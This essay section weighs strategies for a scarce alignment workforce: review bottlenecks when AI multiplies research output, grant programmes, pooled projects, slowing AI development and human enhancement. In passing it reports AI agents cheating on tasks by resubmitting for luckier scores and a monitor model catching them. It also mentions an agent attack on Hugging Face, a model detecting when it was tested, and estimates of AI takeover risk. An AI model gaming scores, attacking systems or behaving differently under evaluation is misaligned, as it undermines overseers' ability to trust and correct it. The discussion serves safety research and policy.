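Models may differ more in research than they do on exams, because research has no list of options to choose from. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the evidence is weaker than it looked. Much of the similarity came from the models answering the same request, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Some similarity remained, and they do not claim to have settled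 the question.

The closest evidence on research itself shows a smaller difference. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI-generated ideas were, by one measure, 7.5% less varied than human papers in the same areas. Ideas from different models also overlapped. Chen's agents also tended to choose approaches that the research literature favoured. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

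People can partly correct this by giving each agent a different direction. When Wen and colleagues did so with nine agents, the agents kept exploring a range of ideas and reached higher scores much faster than nine that chose their own directions. But Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving five agents different human ideas. Variety may matter less when a well-known method already works, as it did for many of their ten failures. On an unsolved problem, a thousand copies that all follow the most popular approach should count as one team.

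### When people can't review all the results

Suppose a team produces 20 results a month, six of them seriously flawed, and its reviewers have 200 hours a month, or ten hours per result. A ten-hour review catches 90% of flawed results, a one-hour review catches 40%, and reviewers never reject a sound result. AI then increases the team's output to 200 results a month, with the same share of flaws. The reviewers still have 200 hours, so they can spend only one hour on each result.

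| Situation | Results reviewed | Sound results accepted | Flawed results accepted | Share of accepted results that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, ten hours each | 20 | 14 | 0.6 | 4% |
| With AI, ten hours each | 20 | 14 | 0.6 | 4% |
| With AI, one hour each | 200 | 140 | 36 | 20% |
| With AI, and tools that make a two-hour review as good as a ten-hour one | 100 | 70 | 3 | 4% |

If the reviewers keep their standards, the team gains nothing unless it can tell in advance which results are worth reviewing. If they review everything quickly, the team gets ten times as many sound results but 60 times as many undetected flaws. The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to face this kind of pressure.

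Combining many results is also harder than checking them one at a time. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. Suppose developers start with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's finding is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and together provide no more evidence than one paper would, the chance falls only to 33%. A reviewer could check each paper carefully, find no mistakes, and still miss the shared assumption.

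Optimists reply that judging research is usually easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. Suppose a result takes 90 hours to produce and ten to check. In 100 hours, a researcher who hands all the production to AI could check ten results instead of producing and checking one. Using AI would therefore give researchers more time for review.

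Carlsmith argues that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must already believe that they could recognise a solution when they found one. He also notes that many industries need better ways of checking AI systems' work, so alignment researchers won't have to develop all of them alone.

This is a good reply when results can be clearly tested, as they can in much of the present work. It is less convincing for the judgements that matter most. Researchers already disagree about which human alignment research is good, and Carlsmith points out that people usually have better evidence that a human colleague is trying to get things right than that an AI is. The contributors whom AI frees from running experiments may also lack the experience to judge them. In Kirgis's study, the researchers who rejected the agents' papers were confident, but they had spent months on the same questions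 and the papers were plainly poor. Reviewers of a new alignment method may know the question less well, and its flaws may be harder to see.

AI reviewers could help, as the useful criticism in that study shows. But Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to look for cheating by other copies of Opus 4.8, and it found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none became a reported result. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, since the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

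## Choosing a strategy when researchers are scarce

The field can staff perhaps three to five independent attempts, and AI systems do not yet judge research well enough to lead additional ones. Training people and founding organisations would raise the number slowly. Funders and governments could also spread their money over many more approaches, pool researchers in one large project, slow AI development to give the same people more time, or try to make people more intelligent. The right choice depends on how large an attempt has to be, how much time is left and which kind of researcher is hardest to find.

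### Spreading effort over many approaches

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, in July 2025 to widen the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the initial £15 million (about $20 million) with the roughly $12 million that Coefficient Giving had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. New backers later brought the total to £27 million.

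The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If all £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

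The fund also served to recruit researchers. Its call for applications welcomed people from fields that had never considered alignment, and several winners came from such fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get. The fund also gave LawZero a grant for its Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

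Recruiting established professors is a promising way to ease the shortage of research leads. They already know how to choose a research direction and supervise others, and they are less likely than a MATS graduate to have absorbed the assumptions of an existing alignment team. They may need time to learn which problems matter, but probably much less than a new graduate needs to learn to lead.

The grants are too small for most of these people to make separate attempts. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, including overheads, the average grant pays for 4.5 person-years, while even a small theory group would need at least 20 to test its idea. All 60 grants together would pay for 270 person-years, enough for 13 of the smallest theory groups or one large empirical group. Most of the projects are better seen as parts that someone else's attempt could use.

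OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives two main reasons. The company thinks no single organisation can make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and it wants outsiders to do "uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods stop working as models improve. (AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) This is the argument for independent teams, and OpenAI's own approach is one of those that could fail. OpenAI had no say in which projects won funding. At the average grant size, its money paid for about 12 of them.

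OpenAI also proposes that companies do the research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders explore concepts and theory. This makes sense for a theory group, but it leaves the companies in charge of nearly all the large experiments, where their shared assumptions do the most harm.

A one-off grant may not keep newcomers in the field either, since an economist whose money runs out can easily go back to economics. The institute had promised another round for the summer of 2026, but according to a later update on the project's website, a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to run other academic grants.

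Spreading effort is the right choice if a handful of people can test an approach and the approaches really differ. But if an attempt needs sixty people and access to unreleased models, sixty small grants would produce no complete attempts. Coefficient Giving has made a larger bet on concentrating effort. Its $160 million for Resolution is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding.

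### Pooling effort in one project

People who think alignment needs hundreds of engineers have good reason to want the field's staff in one place. The most extreme version of this is a single project that both builds and aligns advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this option for the United States and its allies.

One argument for a single project is that it would end competition among Western developers, giving them less reason to neglect safety. They could also combine their computing power, which might give them a larger lead over China, and then use some of that lead to go slowly at the most dangerous stage. Security might improve too, since thieves would have fewer systems to attack and the project could spend more on defending them.

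Forethought finds problems with each of these benefits. Teams inside one project can still race each other. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the model, and a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to slow down. A single project would also remove some good effects of competition, since companies now examine one another's systems and some publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

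Forethought's greatest worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor able to match it, and few outsiders would have enough expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems. It would also work closely with the US government, which makes it easier to imagine a small group using the project to seize permanent control. Checks and balances could help, but Forethought has seen no design that would clearly stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

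Forethought's best guess is that one project would be worse than several, though it calls the question very unclear. The answer depends partly on how hard alignment is. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and accepts that a high enough chance could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Someone who thinks the chance is closer to 50% could accept all of Forethought's reasoning and still prefer one project, provided it would be more careful. Another Forethought note, which its author describes as work in progress, tentatively favours an international AGI project.

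Researchers could pool alignment work without pooling AI development. A joint alignment institute would be much less of a political danger because it would not own the most powerful AI, but it would still be a single point of failure. Four independent teams with a 15% chance each have a 48% chance of at least one success. Suppose a joint institute has a 20% chance of collapsing for reasons unrelated to its research, such as a funder changing its mind or its leaders falling out. To match the four teams, it would need a 60% chance of success if it did not collapse. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, so 20% is not a pessimistic assumption.

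Pooling researchers is therefore best when separate teams would be too small to function. It does little to fix a shortage of team leads with different ideas, and may make it worse, because people who would have led their own teams end up carrying out someone else's plan.

Forethought also suggests compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Or several companies could keep building AI but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Either arrangement could also require that outside alignment teams get access to the models, which would remove one of the main obstacles to an independent empirical attempt.

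### Buying time

A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* summarised the scarcity argument for slowing AI: "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work." MIRI had come to the same view after two decades of trying other things. It began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, then turned to alignment around 2003, when its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought their latest research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed.

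MIRI (2024) announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously after ChatGPT's release than MIRI expected. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If they won't, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later. MIRI doubts this plan will work, but thinks every other plan it knows of is less likely to succeed.

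Lisa, a member of MIRI's own staff, disagreed in a note to the update. She argued that MIRI had more to offer in research than in public campaigning, and that regulators badly needed technical work on safety standards. Her objection is relevant to scarcity because advocacy, though it does not need many alignment researchers, can use up the time of the few whom officials will listen to.

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for something close to MIRI's fallback. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for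 an immediate pause. A version that the programmer Simon Willison quotes had 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever.

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies agreed on shared safety standards.

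A week later, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm might do. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time for alignment.

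In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. The essay, published in November, proposes laws that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF and runs ARC, is more worried. In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He thought the risk would still be exceptionally high under realistic policies, with much of it coming within three years. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the lectures, he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until governments and companies have the security and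 institutions they need to slow down more later.

Christiano's view of his own research is the best evidence that some teams are short of time. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he puts ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. He also doubts he will be doing any relevant research in five to ten years unless politics slows AI down. Small theory groups like ARC may need those five to ten years for their work.

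Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* scenario ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power, proposes the longest delay. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes his team's alternative, in which the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade spent solving alignment.

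### How much work a delay would buy

A field that starts with *N* people and grows by a fraction *r* each year provides *N*((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1) / ln(1 + *r*) person-years of work in *T* years. The table uses McAleese's figures of about 600 technical safety researchers and 21% annual growth.

| Time available | People at the end | Person-years supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 726 | About 660 |
| 3 years | 1,063 | About 2,400 |
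| 4 years | 1,286 | About 3,600 |
| 5 years | 1,556 | About 5,000 |
| 10 years | 4,036 | About 18,000 |

If the field would otherwise have three years, a two-year delay would double the work it can do. To do the same 5,000 person-years of work in three years, the field would have to start with about 1,240 people, so the delay is worth slightly more than immediately doubling the number of researchers. A one-year delay would add about as much work as raising annual growth from 21% to a little over 50%. A training programme is unlikely to add as much work as either delay.

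The totals are much smaller for direct work on superintelligent alignment. Starting with 50 people and growing at the same rate, that group would supply about 200 person-years in three years and 420 in five.

Whether a year or two is enough depends on how hard the problem is. Roger's guesses about how much alignment work is done imply that between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years remain. At 21% growth, the field would take ten years to do the lower amount and about 23 to do the higher, and would employ about 50,000 people by the end of those 23 years. On those guesses, Amodei's delay is far too short and Kokotajlo's is about the minimum needed. But if Amodei is right that current methods mostly need more careful work, a year or two could be plenty.

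The time available without a delay is just as uncertain. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing no evidence that progress will slow by itself within four years. Several forecasters shortened their estimates in November 2026, after METR reported on how quickly AI research was accelerating. *AI #194*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that Kokotajlo's main scenario now had AI rapidly improving itself in 2027. Mowshowitz thought many people had overreacted, and warned readers to be ready for a fairly normal 2029 as well. If only one year were left, the field could do about 660 person-years of work, and a two-year delay would nearly quadruple that.

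### Why person-years may not equal progress

The table counts every year of work as equally useful, which is unlikely, partly because leads are scarce. If 30 of today's 600 researchers can lead, there are 20 people per lead. If the field grew 21% a year without gaining leads, there would be 52 people per lead after five years. Much of the extra labour would go into projects that nobody had time to direct. It could also go to the approach that already has the most staff, which would add little to the chance that some other approach succeeds.

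Delay does have one advantage over hiring, because it leaves time for more steps when each one depends on the last. If a theory group needs five years for such work and has only three, 600 extra colleagues won't help it finish in time, but a two-year delay could.

The value of a year also depends on what researchers can study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to seriously deceive or scheme. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models provide much more evidence. Empirical researchers therefore have good reason to want their extra time late, when models most closely resemble the dangerous ones. Theorists have less reason to wait, since they could have made good use of the years after 2023.

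Slowing AI could reduce the evidence available to teams that learn by correcting each new model. If companies released models half as often, these teams would see fewer generations in five years than they now see in three, although they could examine each one for longer. Staff at the companies could still study unreleased models, so access for outsiders would matter even more.

The field also might not keep growing at 21% during a slowdown. Philanthropists expect much of their new money to come from shares in AI companies, so if a slowdown cut the value of those shares, they could end up paying fewer researchers. But a slowdown might also convince people that the danger is real, which could attract more researchers and public money. Nobody has enough evidence to say which effect would be larger.

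### Objections to slowing down

Competition is the most immediate obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that leading developers increasingly accept that they may need to slow down, but that none can do it alone. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains why pausing may come to set a company back further. Today, a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind. If AI systems did all of a rival's research, the rival could make several months' progress in the same time. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

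A pause by one company would also give the alignment field very little extra time, since the others would reach dangerous capabilities on nearly the same date. The calculation of added research labour holds only if every leading developer slows down.

Geoffrey Irving thinks this is less hopeless than it sounds. Reed quotes him as saying that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the labs and the leaders of a couple of countries, could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown. The two governments have since set up a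 hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of an agreement on pace.

Even willing governments would have trouble enforcing a limit. One option is to let companies continue until a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, and then make them prove that they can control it. Rodriguez likes the logic, because a company that can prove safety quickly loses almost no time. But safety is hard to prove. She reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that its testers could not say whether it was safe. Requiring proof at that stage may also be too late, because the dangerous model would already exist and somebody could steal it.

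The other option is to cap the computing power that a company may use to train one model. Officials can measure computing power more easily than safety, but companies keep finding ways to do more with the same amount, so a fixed cap would restrain them less each year. The cap might have to fall over time just to keep progress steady.

Outside evaluators could help detect cheating, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Mowshowitz supports the idea, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he finds that the companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect commercial secrets. He also suspects that a determined company could still write a misleading version of the risk reports Amodei wants. He raises these problems even though he wants stricter limits than Amodei does.

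Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a two-year delay. MIRI also says it would be an enormous tragedy if people never built superintelligence. Less would be lost if the limit applied only to new and more capable models, because people could keep using existing ones. As Rodriguez points out, doctors, scientists and businesses are still far from making full use of those.

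How to weigh these benefits depends on the size of the risk. If a two-year delay cut the chance of losing everything by even a few percentage points, most people would probably accept later cures. The delay would not be worth it if alignment is nearly solved, or if it would mostly give the lead to a less careful developer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably hold back, but that it is much less clear whether ours can, especially across borders.

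### Making people more intelligent

A more radical strategy is to make the researchers smarter. MIRI reports that Yudkowsky and its then president, Nate Soares, think people should not try to align superintelligence at their current level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer, and let the smarter people work on alignment. Soares adds that regulators would find this easier to judge than AI, because the risks are far lower and success is easier to recognise.

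Enhancement fits the belief that alignment needs an idea that hardly anyone alive could have. In that case, adding a thousand ordinary researchers would not help much, but adding ten exceptional ones might. If alignment is mostly engineering, the field needs more researchers, and enhancement would be a slow way to get them.

The proposal is certainly slow. Nobody can yet copy a working human brain, and nobody can reliably predict when that will be possible. Genetic methods would take at least a generation to produce researchers, and a child born in 2027 would be only 13 when superintelligence arrives in Kokotajlo's scenario. Only a treatment that worked on adults could help in that time, so the proposal needs either a breakthrough or a halt lasting decades.

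The ethical objections are also serious. Children cannot consent to changes made before they are born, and early attempts could harm them. If only rich people or powerful states could afford enhancement, it could entrench their advantage. A copied brain might be a person, with a claim not to be duplicated, altered or switched off for a research project. A very intelligent person could also want things that are bad for everyone else, so part of the alignment problem would apply to humans too.

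### Which beliefs favour which strategy

The table gives the strategy that each set of beliefs favours most. The times are approximate, and someone unsure which of two rows is right has a reason to support both strategies.

| Belief about the difficulty | Time available without a delay | What is scarcest | Strategy favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods nearly work, and people can correct the remaining faults | A few years | Careful testers and reviewers | Improve the companies' existing programmes; slow down briefly when tests fall behind |
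| Several different ideas are promising, and small groups can test them | Five years or more | Leads with different assumptions | Spread grants widely and recruit leads from other fields |
| Any of several approaches could work, but few people can direct one | Six years or more | Experienced leads | Train leads and help them to found organisations |
| Alignment is a large engineering problem with parts that people can divide up | Three to five years | Engineers, computing power and model access | Pool researchers in one or two large teams |
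| Most of the remaining work consists of experiments with clear scores | One to three years | Research contributors | Automate the experiments and keep people for review |
| Each step depends on the last, and the sequence takes five to ten years | Less than five years | Time | Slow AI development by agreement |
| Alignment needs an idea beyond today's researchers | Too little for any current team | People able to have the idea | Halt AI development for decades and enhance human intelligence |

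Buying time combines well with nearly every other strategy. It gives new leads time to learn, small groups time to test their ideas and reviewers time to check what automated researchers produce. Enhancement requires buying time. Buying time is least compatible with relying on better AI tools, because limits on dangerous models may also hold back the models that alignment researchers hope to use.

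Spreading researchers across many teams and pooling them in one both need the same leads, but a funder can do some of each. Resolution plans to pass on part of its grant to other researchers, and a large team could share its engineers and computing power with small groups that keep their own plans. Independent alignment teams would be much harder to combine with a single project to build AI, because they would depend on that project for access to models and would have no rival developer to take their work to if it ignored their warnings.
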